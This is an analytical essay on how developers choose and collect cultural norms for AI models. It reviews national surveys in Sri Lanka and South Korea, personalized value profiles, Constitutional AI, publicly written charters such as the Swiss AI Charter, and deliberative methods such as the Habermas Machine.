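The assistant could follow her government's wishes, but these are different from the people's norms. A ministry that pays for care homes would save money if the assistant gave Answer X, whatever the public thinks. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) rejects the idea that governing a territory gives someone the right to determine how AI is used. Mukherjee and Mathew concede that authoritarian governments could use a community's own charter to enforce conformity. Political parties are also an unreliable guide to the public's norms. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the issue that most divided a country's parties also most divided its public in only 45% of 121 countries.

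The national majority has a better claim than the ministry to set the model's norms, but a minority may see the majority as outsiders too. For example, a gay man might ask a model for advice about telling his parents. Kazeev and Phan point out that most people in many countries reject homosexuality, and that a model faithful to the majority's views might treat his attraction as an illness. Following the norms of smaller communities would help some minorities, such as speakers of a second language, but it would not help him if his community agrees with the majority. A daughter who wants Answer Z in a community that favours Answer X has the same problem.

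People living abroad may belong to several communities. If the daughter moved away ten years ago, her location suggests one set of norms and her language another, and her father may hold her to a third. Yao and colleagues judged membership by seven criteria, including nationality, length of residence, main language, family background and the culture a person identifies with. They accepted only people for whom these consistently indicated the same community. This is sensible for studying a culture, but it probably excludes many emigrants, so a model trained on the data would learn little about them.

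Norms can also change while a developer is collecting them. Yao and colleagues asked participants what they themselves thought and what they believed their community expected. The answers were similar but not identical, and the researchers suggest that beliefs about the community may lag behind people's own views. Suppose most daughters privately think a flat nearby is fine, but each believes the neighbours would disapprove. A default based on what people think others expect would help preserve a rule that few of them support. Good advice would also include the private views, but not rely on them alone, because the daughter would then be unprepared for her neighbours' remarks. Models asked to play members of a culture usually gave answers closer to the perceived expectations, so a developer who uses them in place of people may get outdated answers.

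### When a common norm is wrong

A widespread norm can still be bad, but before using this as an argument against local adaptation, it helps to separate what people do from what they approve of. Kazeev and Phan report that roughly nine in ten survey respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt consider getting a job through connections common. They treat this as evidence of local preferences, but people can hate a practice they call common. Another of their examples shows the difference more clearly. UNICEF estimates that adults use violent discipline on about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 in a given month, yet only about 30% of adults believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that copied common practice would endorse something most adults consider unnecessary.

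Sometimes people do approve of harmful norms, though. Kazeev and Phan cite the views that castes should be segregated in India and that wife-beating is acceptable in some circumstances, each of which has hundreds of millions of supporters.

One reply is that a default need only be legitimate, not correct. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, even someone who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't convince everyone else with evidence and reasoning. Building the theory into AI would therefore force it on people who reasonably disagree. The paper recommends looking for a fair way to choose principles that people with different beliefs could each accept for their own reasons.

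*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), however, holds that legitimacy depends on first recognising people's right to discuss and influence the principles. A company that copies a default from a national survey does not meet this standard, because the respondents never agreed to set a chatbot's behaviour.

Kazeev and Phan answer that a fair process can also produce a bad norm, since majorities have often endorsed discrimination. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* accepts this too, and allows limits on oppressive or harmful practices even where most people support those practices. The appeal to legitimacy works when several answers are reasonable, but not when a norm permits serious harm to someone. The question of the father's care usually has several reasonable answers, and Kazeev and Phan themselves call advice "incompetent, not principled" if it ignores a culture's reliance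 on family in old age.

The argument for local norms therefore supports using them only as a default, and only where reasonable people disagree. That default should start from the norms of the people it affects, within limits, and a user should be able to override it by saying she wants something else.

### Fitting the model to each user

If people in the same country disagree so much, a developer could fit the model to each person instead of to a group. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried this with a 57-item questionnaire that scores how much a person cares about each of 19 values, relative to their own average. For each question the user asks, another model rates each value's relevance as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the user's score for that value, then tells the model to stress the two values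 with the highest results. It also lists relevant values that the user cares less about, so that the model can play them down.

For the daughter, three of the values might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Value | How much she cares | Relevance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | +1.0 | 1 | +1.0 |
| Caring for people close to her | +0.6 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Tradition | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

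The model would give more weight to independence and caring and less to tradition, so its answer would be something like Answer Z. A sister with the opposite scores for independence and tradition would get something closer to Answer X.

The researchers tested the method on 152 varied profiles, chosen from those of 959 Americans. It reflected people's values better than giving the model either their age, gender, ethnicity and politics or their whole profile. Adding further training worked best. The scores measure whether a reply expresses a person's values, not whether its advice is good.

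A general profile may also be a poor guide to a particular situation. Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's answers to a shorter, 21-item questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete case. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities changed with the topic. On average, participants put conformity ahead of independence on law and justice, but put independence well ahead on personal life choices. The daughter's question is about both her own life and her duty to someone else, so her profile might not settle it.

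Fitting a model to each user has two more weaknesses. Most users will never fill in a 57-item questionnaire, and a model fitted only to the daughter's values has no information about what her father and siblings expect. Yao and colleagues suggest using the community's norms as a first guess when the model has little information about a user, and revising that guess as the user reveals more. This seems the most workable combination, provided the model does revise its guess.

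### What users say they want

In June 2026, Cohere reported a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries, recruited through social media and research contacts. Half worked in technology or engineering, and 85% used AI at least daily, so they were far from typical users.

Of these respondents, 63% said AI had violated their cultural norms at least once, and 38% rated its understanding of their culture below 5 out of 10. Cohere reports that 67% agreed moderately or strongly that AI would further marginalise their culture or reduce it to stereotypes. That figure includes people who chose 3, the midpoint of the five-point scale. Many of the complaints were about formality, mixed languages and Western accounts of history. People who want these problems fixed may not want a chatbot to tell them their neighbours' views on, for example, what children owe their parents.

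For the Re3Culture paper, Yao and colleagues asked people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore how necessary it is to align language models with culture. More than 80% chose "somewhat necessary", "very necessary" or "highly necessary". The only other option was "not necessary at all", so three of the four options counted as support. Participants were recruited through local annotation companies and had to have some familiarity with language models. The dataset has 924 participants, but the paper doesn't report how many answered this question.

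Neither survey asked people whether they would prefer a model to follow their country's norms, their community's or their own. Yao and colleagues asked why people avoid using language models for personal and value-laden questions, and the answers included cultural mismatch and a lack of personal context. A default set of national norms could not supply that personal context.

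## Collecting norms with a survey

Once a developer has decided whose norms a model should follow, it has to find out what those norms are. Existing value surveys rarely ask questions such as what a daughter owes her widowed father, so some researchers run their own. *LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed norms in Sri Lanka and used the results to train models. *KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger survey in South Korea to test models.

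### Deciding who counts

A survey needs a population, meaning everyone the result should describe. For the public-services assistant, this could be all citizens, all adult residents, or anyone who might use the service, including relatives abroad who handle a parent's pension. If the developer leaves emigrants out at this stage, no later step can add their views.

The developer also has to decide whether it wants one result for the whole country or one for each language community. If the smaller community makes up 10% of the population, a survey of 1,000 people will include only about 100 of its members, which is too few to say much about that community's norms. The developer would have to recruit more of its members to report a separate result for it.

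### Drawing the sample

With a random sample, the developer can work out in advance how many people it needs:

n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²

Here n is the number of people to survey, and p is the share who give a particular answer. E is the margin of error, or how far the survey's figure may be from the true one. The value of z depends on the confidence level, which is how often a survey run this way would give a figure within that margin. For 95% confidence z is 1.96, and for 85% it is 1.44. Nobody knows p before the survey, so researchers usually set it at 0.5, which gives the largest n.

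For a margin of 3 points at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 1,067

For a 3-point margin of error, the developer needs about 1,070 respondents. Halving the margin to 1.5 points requires four times as many, about 4,270, while a 5-point margin requires only 385. The size of the country hardly affects these numbers, but a community that wants its own result with a 3-point margin needs 1,070 respondents of its own.

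The formula only covers error due to chance in random sampling, and real random samples are expensive. For the surveys that Shankar and colleagues used, which cover countries including Sri Lanka and South Korea, Pew divided each country into areas, picked places within them at random and then selected households systematically. Many online surveys instead take whoever volunteers.

Weighting can correct some of the resulting bias. Suppose people over 60 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, and 70% of them favour Answer X (the daughter's duty comes first), compared with 40% of everyone else. Support for Answer X is then 46% in the country but 43% in the raw survey. Weighting the older group's answers to count for 20% of the total instead of 10% brings the survey figure back to 46%.

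But older people who fill in online surveys may be less traditional than others their age. If only 50% of the older people in the sample favour Answer X, the weighted figure is 42%, and surveying ten times as many volunteers won't make it more accurate. An error of this size could also change the result of a close vote on the default.

A skewed sample does less harm when researchers compare countries, provided the skew is similar everywhere, so the mostly student samples of Eriksson and colleagues were still useful. But the study had a median of 54 ratings for each scenario in each society. On a yes-or-no question, 54 people give a margin of error of 13 percentage points, which is far too wide for setting one country's default.

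### Choosing and translating the questions

General questions often produce broad agreement that doesn't help resolve a particular case. In the Sri Lankan survey, 93% of respondents endorsed family and 83% endorsed independence, but those results don't settle what the daughter should do. A question about her situation would give a more useful answer, but only for that situation. Developers can also ask people directly about rules for a model, as a survey of Swiss residents did.

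The wording of a question also affects the answers. In a pilot by Muthugala and colleagues, many people rated "political freedom" as not very important when the question named it, but supported it more strongly when a scenario described it. The researchers think people were unfamiliar with the term, so they used more scenarios.

Translation can introduce similar problems. Shankar and colleagues gave overlapping sets of questions to several translators, compared the versions, and had the translators or a senior bilingual reviewer settle the differences. They then machine-translated some questions back into English to look for changes in meaning. The translators' work cost $125 in total, so even projects with small budgets can afford this step.

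### Deciding what counts as endorsement

A common rule for turning survey percentages into norms is to accept anything that more than half of respondents endorse. This treats 51% support the same as 97% and discards anything with 49%. A stricter threshold gives a shorter list that fewer people would dispute, but it leaves out more of the views on which respondents disagree.

The result also depends on the type of question. If people have to pick the most important of four values, each value may get less than 50% of the answers, even if everyone holds all four. Keeping the full range of answers avoids this problem, but the developer still has to choose a default later.

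### The Sri Lankan survey

Muthugala and colleagues started with 51 candidate values. Most came from the World Values Survey, Hofstede's questionnaire and the Political Compass, an online political test. To find values missing from these sources, the researchers asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, what Sri Lankans value, and added 15 of the suggestions.

The survey had 41 main questions in Sinhala, Tamil and English and ran online for 30 days. The researchers wanted 385 respondents but got 205. Of these, 162 were Sinhalese, the country's majority group, and only three were Burghers, a small minority of partly European descent.

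The researchers used 85% confidence, which gives a margin of about 5 points either way. At the more usual 95%, it is about 7:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 205) ≈ 0.068

They also corrected for the size of Sri Lanka's population, but this reduces the margin by less than a thousandth of a percent. Neither margin accounts for the bias from letting people volunteer online.

They kept the 40 values that more than half of respondents endorsed. Some of the results:

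| Value | Endorsed by | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for elders | 97.4% | Yes |
| Accountability | 92.2% | Yes |
| Non-violence | 91.2% | Yes |
| Justice | 52.7% | Yes |
| Equality | 52.5% | Yes |
| Community | 46.9% | No |
| Peace | 31.6% | No |
| Democracy | 10.7% | No |
| Anti-corruption | 7.9% | No |

At 95% confidence, seven values are within the margin of error of the 50% cut-off, including justice and equality, which passed, and community, which failed. A two-thirds cut-off would have left 30 values and removed justice, equality and patriotism. Muthugala and colleagues chose 50% because a stricter cut-off might have excluded values that are widely held but vary between groups.

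The lowest scores are hard to believe, since it would be strange for people to endorse non-violence and accountability but not peace or fighting corruption. Some of the questions probably didn't measure what the researchers intended. The researchers also warn against reading the low scores to mean that these things matter little to Sri Lankans.

The cut-off also seems to have had little effect on the training data. Eight of the 11 rejected values, including peace and community, are still categories in the list the researchers gave a model to label news with. The other three appear as keywords under other values, such as anti-corruption under accountability.

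### From news to training examples

The researchers took 73,068 records from English-language Sri Lankan news published between 2009 and 2023. GPT-5-Mini matched 46,717 of them to a value. The same model then turned the matched records into short situations, each with an explanation of how it supports a Sri Lankan value. This produced about 150,000 examples, which the researchers translated into Sinhala with Google Translate.

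In one example, a university enforces court orders and involves the police during a student siege. According to the explanation, this supports the Sri Lankan value of authority. The students could have appealed to self-expression, which includes "political activism" among its keywords and had more support among respondents (78%, against 66% for authority). But the instructions to GPT-5-Mini only allowed explanations of how a situation supports a value. The examples therefore provide little training in handling conflicts between values, which is what the daughter needs help with.

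### Scores before and after training

To test the result, Muthugala and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 questions, each with two statements, A and B. The model has to say whether A, B, both or neither can be justified. The team adapted 491 questions from Sri Lankan school exams, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the other 509, and Sri Lankan students checked the benchmark. One question asks how to deal peacefully with a colleague who spreads false rumours, and the options are to spread a rumour about him or to talk to him calmly in private.

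They trained three open models on the news examples in both languages, plus 50,000 general examples in Sinhala. They trained one version of the smallest model by updating all its parameters and another with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

| Model and training | Correct in English | Correct in Sinhala | Unusable answers in Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
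| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters | 72.9% → 92.5% | 49.1% → 80.1% | 34.5% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 72.9% → 73.9% | 49.1% → 84.1% | 34.5% → 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 72.6% → 73.6% | 56.3% → 73.5% | 25.5% → 1.6% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 81.3% → 73.0% | 65.5% → 40.8% | 0% → 0% |

Qwen3.5-9B improved mostly because more of its answers were in a usable format. Before training, it gave no usable answer to a quarter of the Sinhala questions and got about 76% of the rest right. After training, it nearly always gave a usable answer, and about 75% of those were right.

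Even that 75% may not reflect much judgment. The paper also reports the average F1 score across the four possible answers. A model that always answers "A" scores 2p/(1 + p) on that answer, where p is the share of questions for which A is correct, and 0 on the other three. If p is 0.74, the average is 0.21. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.21 in English both before and after training, with about 74% of its answers correct, so it was probably answering "A" almost every time.

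Qwen3.5-4B did learn more than the format. When the researchers trained all its parameters, its English F1 rose from 0.21 to at least 0.84. With LoRA, it improved in Sinhala but barely changed in English.

Cohere's Aya Expanse got worse in both languages after training and often rejected both statements when one was correct. Muthugala and colleagues attribute this to the training method rather than the data. They gave every model a single pass through the examples, which taught it to write explanations, whereas the benchmark requires choosing a label.

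Aya did improve at writing explanations. After training, its average score from three annotators rose from 5.3 to 8.8 out of 10 in English, and from 1.8 to 5.4 in Sinhala. But this test rewards answers in the style of the training data. For example, one item describes police arresting a businessman's widow on suspicion of involvement in his death. The original Aya wrote that suspects are innocent until proven guilty. The trained version wrote that the arrest supports the Sri Lankan value of justice. The second answer follows the format better, but many people would prefer the first.

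Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 95% in both languages without any of this training. Telling it to apply Sri Lankan norms instead of universal values changed its accuracy by less than two points. The benchmark therefore seems to test mostly values that people in many countries share. Muthugala and colleagues accept that the values are not unique to Sri Lanka, and say they are testing whether models can apply them in Sri Lankan settings. However, their "Sri Lankan" prompt asks for "Sinhalese Buddhist customs", which leaves out the country's Tamils, Muslims and Christians.

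### What is still local

The survey answers, news events and exam questions came from Sri Lanka, and the researchers chose the keywords for each value by hand. But they used GPT-5-Mini to interpret what each event implied about Sri Lankan values. The cultural bias of language models, which the project set out to correct, could do the most damage at this step.

To check GPT-5-Mini's work, the researchers had three Sri Lankan annotators independently label 100 news items and review 100 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.81 on the labels, 0.82 on whether the scenario fitted the value and 0.75 on whether the explanation was adequate, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These scores show strong agreement among the annotators, but they don't measure how often GPT-5-Mini was right. The annotators also reviewed less than 0.1% of all the scenarios.

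Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their respondents were volunteers and included few people from some minorities. The 50% rule may exclude values that matter a great deal to some groups. Tamil speakers could take the survey in their own language, but the training data and the benchmark contain no Tamil.

LKValues is good evidence that a small team can improve a small model's performance on Sinhala questions, but much weaker evidence that the model now follows Sri Lankan norms. The second claim would have been stronger if Sri Lankans had written even a few thousand of the explanations.

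### A larger survey in South Korea

KorNAT relied more on people than LKValues did. Lee and colleagues took topics from a year of Korean news and from reports on social conflict. GPT-3.5 drafted about 4,000 questions on social values, and 34 people revised them. Then 6,174 Koreans gave their opinions, so each question in the test has answers from people. In LKValues, people answered 41 questions and a model extended the results to thousands of situations.

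The Korean team also screened out careless respondents. It mixed in questions with an obvious answer and pairs of questions with the same meaning but different wording, and discarded the answers of everyone who failed these checks. It then weighted the remaining answers by age, gender, education, region and income. People aged 60 and over were 20.0% of the population but 11.5% of respondents, so the age weight for the group as a whole was 20.0/11.5, or about 1.7.

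Despite the large total, an average of only 219 people answered each question. Lee and colleagues report an average error of 5.5 points. The simple formula for the margin of error gives 6.6 points at 95% confidence, hardly better than in Sri Lanka. The extra people let the team ask far more questions, but not measure the answers to each one more precisely. The sample was also online, so weighting could not remove all of its bias.

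KorNAT keeps the full range of opinion instead of applying a threshold. A model's score on a question is the share of Koreans who chose the same answer. When answers were grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, the highest possible average was 0.626, because the most popular position had about 63% support on average. Google's PaLM-2 came closest, with 0.532. HyperCLOVA X, from the Korean company Naver, scored 0.318 because it often chose "neutral", although it did best on a separate test of knowledge about Korea and school subjects. A model scores highest by siding with the majority every time, which may not be what people want from an adviser.

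### What Korea has done since

*Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (2024) describes a public ranking of Korean models that includes KorNAT's questions. Some developers have also written their own tests. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that a model from the telecoms company KT beat the models it was compared with on Korean society and culture, partly on benchmarks KT developed itself.

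The government has focused more on capability. It launched a national model project in June 2025 to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. A test suite from Seoul National University has 9,396 questions on science, mathematics, emotional understanding, common sense, literature and following instructions, but no section on social values. 서 (2026) reports in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'* that foreign models came first in every area.

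Ordinary users got a formal say in the national project in August 2026, when the science ministry recruited 200 people to try four Korean models for the second round of the competition. The column *독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나* (안, 2026) reports that the ministry matched the panel to the population by sex and age, from teenagers to people in their sixties. The panel therefore had no one aged 70 or older, an age group that often depends on family care.

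In the national AI model project, user ratings counted for 25 of the 100 points, expert assessments for 35 and benchmarks for 40. The startup Motif had the highest score on a global benchmark but came last overall and was eliminated. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company asked whether the users had known which model they were rating. Even a blind test would only have let users choose between finished models, not say which norms those models should follow.

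Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and start a separate programme for more advanced models in March. KorNAT's public opinion data dates from 2023, and its creators warned that it would need regular updates.

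## Writing rules for a model with the public

In the Sri Lankan and Korean projects, people answered questions and researchers decided what the answers meant for a model. The public can also work on the rules directly, by proposing principles for a charter, voting on principles drafted by experts, or discussing principles until a group agrees on a text. The developer then has to get a model to follow the charter, whoever wrote it.

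### How a charter trains a model

The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model that has the charter in front of it does the judging that paid raters would otherwise do:

1. The developer collects two or more answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge, which can be the model in training or a different one, reads the answers together with a principle and picks the one that fits it better.
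3. The developer repeats this for thousands of prompts and keeps the judge's choices as training data.
4. Preference optimization makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones the judge picked.

Anthropic's version adds an earlier stage in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answers, then trains on the rewrites.

Suppose the charter calls for answers that are as unbiased as possible, and the prompt is the daughter's question about her widowed father. The judge would probably prefer Answer Y, which gives equal weight to duty and the alternatives, to Answer X (her duty) or Answer Z (her own choice). After enough comparisons like this, the model will give balanced answers to family questions, even if the charter never mentions families.

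*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written charter much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. That is true of the charter's text, but the charter affects the model only through the judge's reading of it. If the judge considered a particular answer neutral, it would push the model towards that answer, and nobody could discover this by reading the charter.

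### Principles from the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) from CIP and Anthropic had members of the American public write a charter, then trained a model on it. They believe they were the first to do this.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but could not match it in race. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the statements, but it also excluded people who may later use these models.

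Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. To show what a suitable statement looked like, the researchers supplied 21, of which seven drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. The results became a charter in four steps:

1. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no way to report anything.
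2. Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to their votes. The researchers ranked the statements with a formula that gives a high score only when both groups tend to agree.
3. They worked down the ranking until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

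Making the public's constitution the same length as Anthropic's made the two easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail. It also meant that the length of a company's document determined how many of the public's ideas were included.

Participants agreed about most statements. On the median one, the shares agreeing and disagreeing were 75 percentage points apart (for example, 85% and 10%). Strong opposition in the smaller group could keep out a statement that most participants supported, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* isn't quite right to call the process "a kind of rule by the majority". The drawback of requiring agreement is that the charter leaves out whatever people disagree about. If one group wanted chatbots to stress family duty and the other wanted them to stress personal choice, both statements would fail, and the daughter's question would be left to other principles.

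The public's charter and Anthropic's shared roughly half their concepts. The public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities. Most of its principles described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused on what it should avoid. Anthropic borrowed from documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while members of the public seem to have come up with most of their principles themselves.

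Huang and colleagues then trained two models in the same way, one on each charter. Their scores on tests of knowledge and school mathematics were within half a percentage point of each other. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a stereotype test, with a relatively large improvement on disability. People who chatted with both models side by side noticed little difference in how helpful or harmful they were. The largest gap in their ratings corresponds to one model being preferred in about 53% of comparisons.

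On political survey questions, the public's model matched Americans' answers 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the other model did, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore do more of what people asked for and still match their survey answers less well, so survey scores could mislead anyone who uses them to check whether public input worked.

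Huang and colleagues also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models' answers. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, and the other model refused to answer. Given a complaint about a shopper with too many items in the express lane, the public's model suggested assuming good intentions, while the other declined to make negative judgments about someone's shopping. Because the prompts were written to bring out differences, the examples don't show how often ordinary users would notice any.

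They also had no direct measure of whether either model obeyed its charter. *C3AI* (2025) points out that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any given principle. Two other gaps matter for local norms. Every principle counted equally, though people surely care about some more than others, and the charter gave no guidance for when two conflicted.

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

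### Principles from experts

Researchers drafted the Swiss AI Charter and then asked the public about it. The charter is for Apertus, a family of models from the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which publish the training data and code along with the models. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how the charter was developed and used.

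The team started from values it associates with Switzerland's constitution, such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. It wrote 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. Article 10, for instance, requires that humans keep control, that the model show no interests of its own, and that it help people stay independent in their decisions.

To find out whether the public agreed, the team surveyed 163 Swiss residents, whom it recruited through the online platform Prolific and a laboratory at ETH. About 88% of them passed an attention check. They read each article in full and said how far chatbots should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". This table adds together the two kinds of yes and the two kinds of no for six of the articles:

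| Article | Yes | Neutral or unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Preventing harm | 97.8% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 2. Knowledge and reasoning | 96.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 3. Respectful communication | 91.4% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 6. Limits of professional advice | 88.1% | 6.0% | 5.9% |
| 7. Collective decision-making | 87.5% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| 9. Long-term thinking | 86.0% | 9.7% | 4.3% |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues leave out neutral answers and report agreement rates from 92.6% to 99.4% across the articles. They give the average as 97.3%, but the 11 rates they list average 96.4%. The smallest published percentage, 0.5%, also doesn't fit the stated sample of 163, in which one person would be 0.6%. These errors are too small to change the finding that hardly anyone objected to any article.

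The respondents also ranked the articles by importance. Knowledge and reasoning came first by a wide margin. Collective decision-making, which contains much of what is distinctively Swiss about the charter, came near the bottom, as did the article on resolving conflicts between values.

### Who judged Apertus

The team trained Apertus on 226 examples based on the charter and put a summary of the charter into the instructions it recommends to operators. The team also had a judge score answers against the charter, but only for prompts the team considered controversial, meaning that a good answer depends on a person's values. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, identified these prompts. Its choices matched human labels 73% of the time, but the task was hard for people too, as the volunteers who supplied the labels were unanimous on only 52% of the items. With some prompts from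 other collections, the controversial set came to 72,698, about 16% of the total. A standard scoring model, trained to recognise generally good answers, scored answers to the other 380,537.

For each controversial prompt, five models wrote answers while playing various characters, including one based on the charter, and Apertus added ten of its own. This gave the judge a range of viewpoints to choose from.

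Qwen3-32B was also the judge. It read the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The team used the probabilities that Qwen gave to all nine numbers, which allows finer distinctions than a single rating. If Qwen gives a 6 a probability of 20%, a 7 50% and an 8 30%, the score is:

0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1

Qwen then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them. The reward for an answer was the share of Apertus's own ten answers that it equalled or beat, so an answer that did at least as well as eight of them got a reward of 0.8. Training made the model more likely to produce answers with high rewards.

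To test the judge, the team had Qwen make a good answer steadily worse by adding false facts, typing errors or contradictions, and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. A judge can pass this test by noticing such errors, so passing doesn't show whether Qwen can tell when an answer departs from Swiss neutrality, or whether Swiss people would agree with its ratings. Qwen also wrote some of the answers it judged, so any leaning it has on family or politics could have entered the training data in several ways.

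Hernández-Cano and colleagues measured public support for the charter, but not how much the charter changed Apertus's answers. They didn't compare the model with a version trained without the charter.

They also planned to let other institutions and communities help revise the charter. In April 2026, the project's co-lead still described the charter in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* as reflecting "our current view" of how models ought to behave (Schlag, 2026). But he wrote that the judging now involves several open models, which should make the result less dependent on the leanings of any one of them.

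Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026, and the document is now called the Apertus Charter. Public AI, which offers the model internationally, writes in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the new version "strengthens adherence" to the charter, but gives no measurements. Neither EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) nor Swiss AI's model documentation, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, mentions a public revision.

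### What agreement with a principle shows

Hernández-Cano and colleagues conclude that their charter captures shared Swiss values. Their survey is much stronger evidence that the values are shared than that they are specifically Swiss. Most people anywhere would probably agree that a chatbot should use verified facts and avoid causing harm, and the team didn't survey people in another country about the articles.

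Agreement on a principle can also hide disagreement about how to apply it. Under Article 3, the model should avoid taking sides too soon and should distinguish defending fundamental rights from taking contested partisan positions. Over 90% of respondents approved of this article. In 2021, Swiss voters accepted a ban on full face coverings by only 51.2% to 48.8%. Some opponents saw the ban as a violation of religious freedom, which would make it a matter of fundamental rights. Supporters could reply that this view is a contested position on which the model should stay neutral. Both sides could endorse Article 3 and still expect different answers from the model.

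The same thing happens with the daughter's question. People who favour X can appeal to the clause on recognising differences in cultural values, and people who favour Z can appeal to the clause on respecting autonomy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest having participants judge particular cases or showing them examples of what a model does.

The length of the articles makes the Swiss figures harder to interpret. Under Article 7, the model should present information neutrally, but also prefer local and decentralized solutions and encourage gradual change over radical shifts. The last two are political positions that many people reject. A respondent who liked most of the eight clauses could not object to one separately.

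Two American studies asked more demanding questions. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), 51 people chose between two machine-written charters, once for themselves and once for governing AI across the US population. Choosing shows whether people prefer a text to an alternative, whereas the Swiss respondents had only one text to approve. Asking twice also separates what people want for themselves from what they would accept as a common rule.

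*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked 1,789 adults to choose between two of five values, such as safety and autonomy, in each of ten scenarios. Participants saw every scenario twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. After exclusions, participants made the same choice both times in 79% of cases on average. They took about nine seconds longer on the scenarios where they switched, which suggests that they were torn rather than careless. A developer who counts people who switched as firm supporters of one value will overstate how settled the public is. Those people may also gain the most from hearing the arguments before they decide.

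### Discussing the rules first

In deliberation, people hear evidence and each other's reasons before they decide. Huang and colleagues only had participants submit statements and vote, without deliberation, and think discussion could have produced a more considered result.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum on how chatbots should behave. About 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, talked in small online groups and put questions to experts. They filled in the same questionnaire before and after, so the organisers could measure how opinions changed. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose. By the end, most participants also accepted that a chatbot may draw on a user's past conversations, as long as the user knows about it.

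That condition is more useful to a developer than a high approval rating, because it specifies what the model should do. The shift in attitudes to AI calls for more caution, because a company that sells AI organised the event, and people who spend hours with briefing material may shift towards whatever view it favours.

Software can do part of the work of a discussion leader. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described one such tool, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and tested it on British policy questions, with more than 5,000 participants in total. It works like this:

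1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafts several statements that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one with the best overall support.
4. The members criticise this draft, and the model uses their criticisms to write a new set.
5. The members choose between the revised statements.

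Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The process is much cheaper than an assembly because participants don't have to meet, but this also means they can't question each other. The language model's wording could introduce assumptions about what counts as common ground. People can also agree on a statement because it is vague, which would repeat the problem with the Swiss articles.

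Deliberation could produce a rule for the public-services assistant that no one would have proposed at the start. Suppose a group includes members of both language communities, a woman who took in her own father and a man who chose a care home. A vote on "the assistant should respect family duty" would split them. After hearing how the two decisions turned out, they might agree that the assistant should first ask what the father needs and what the siblings can do, then describe the community's expectations without presenting them as an obligation. The developer could give this rule to a judge unchanged.

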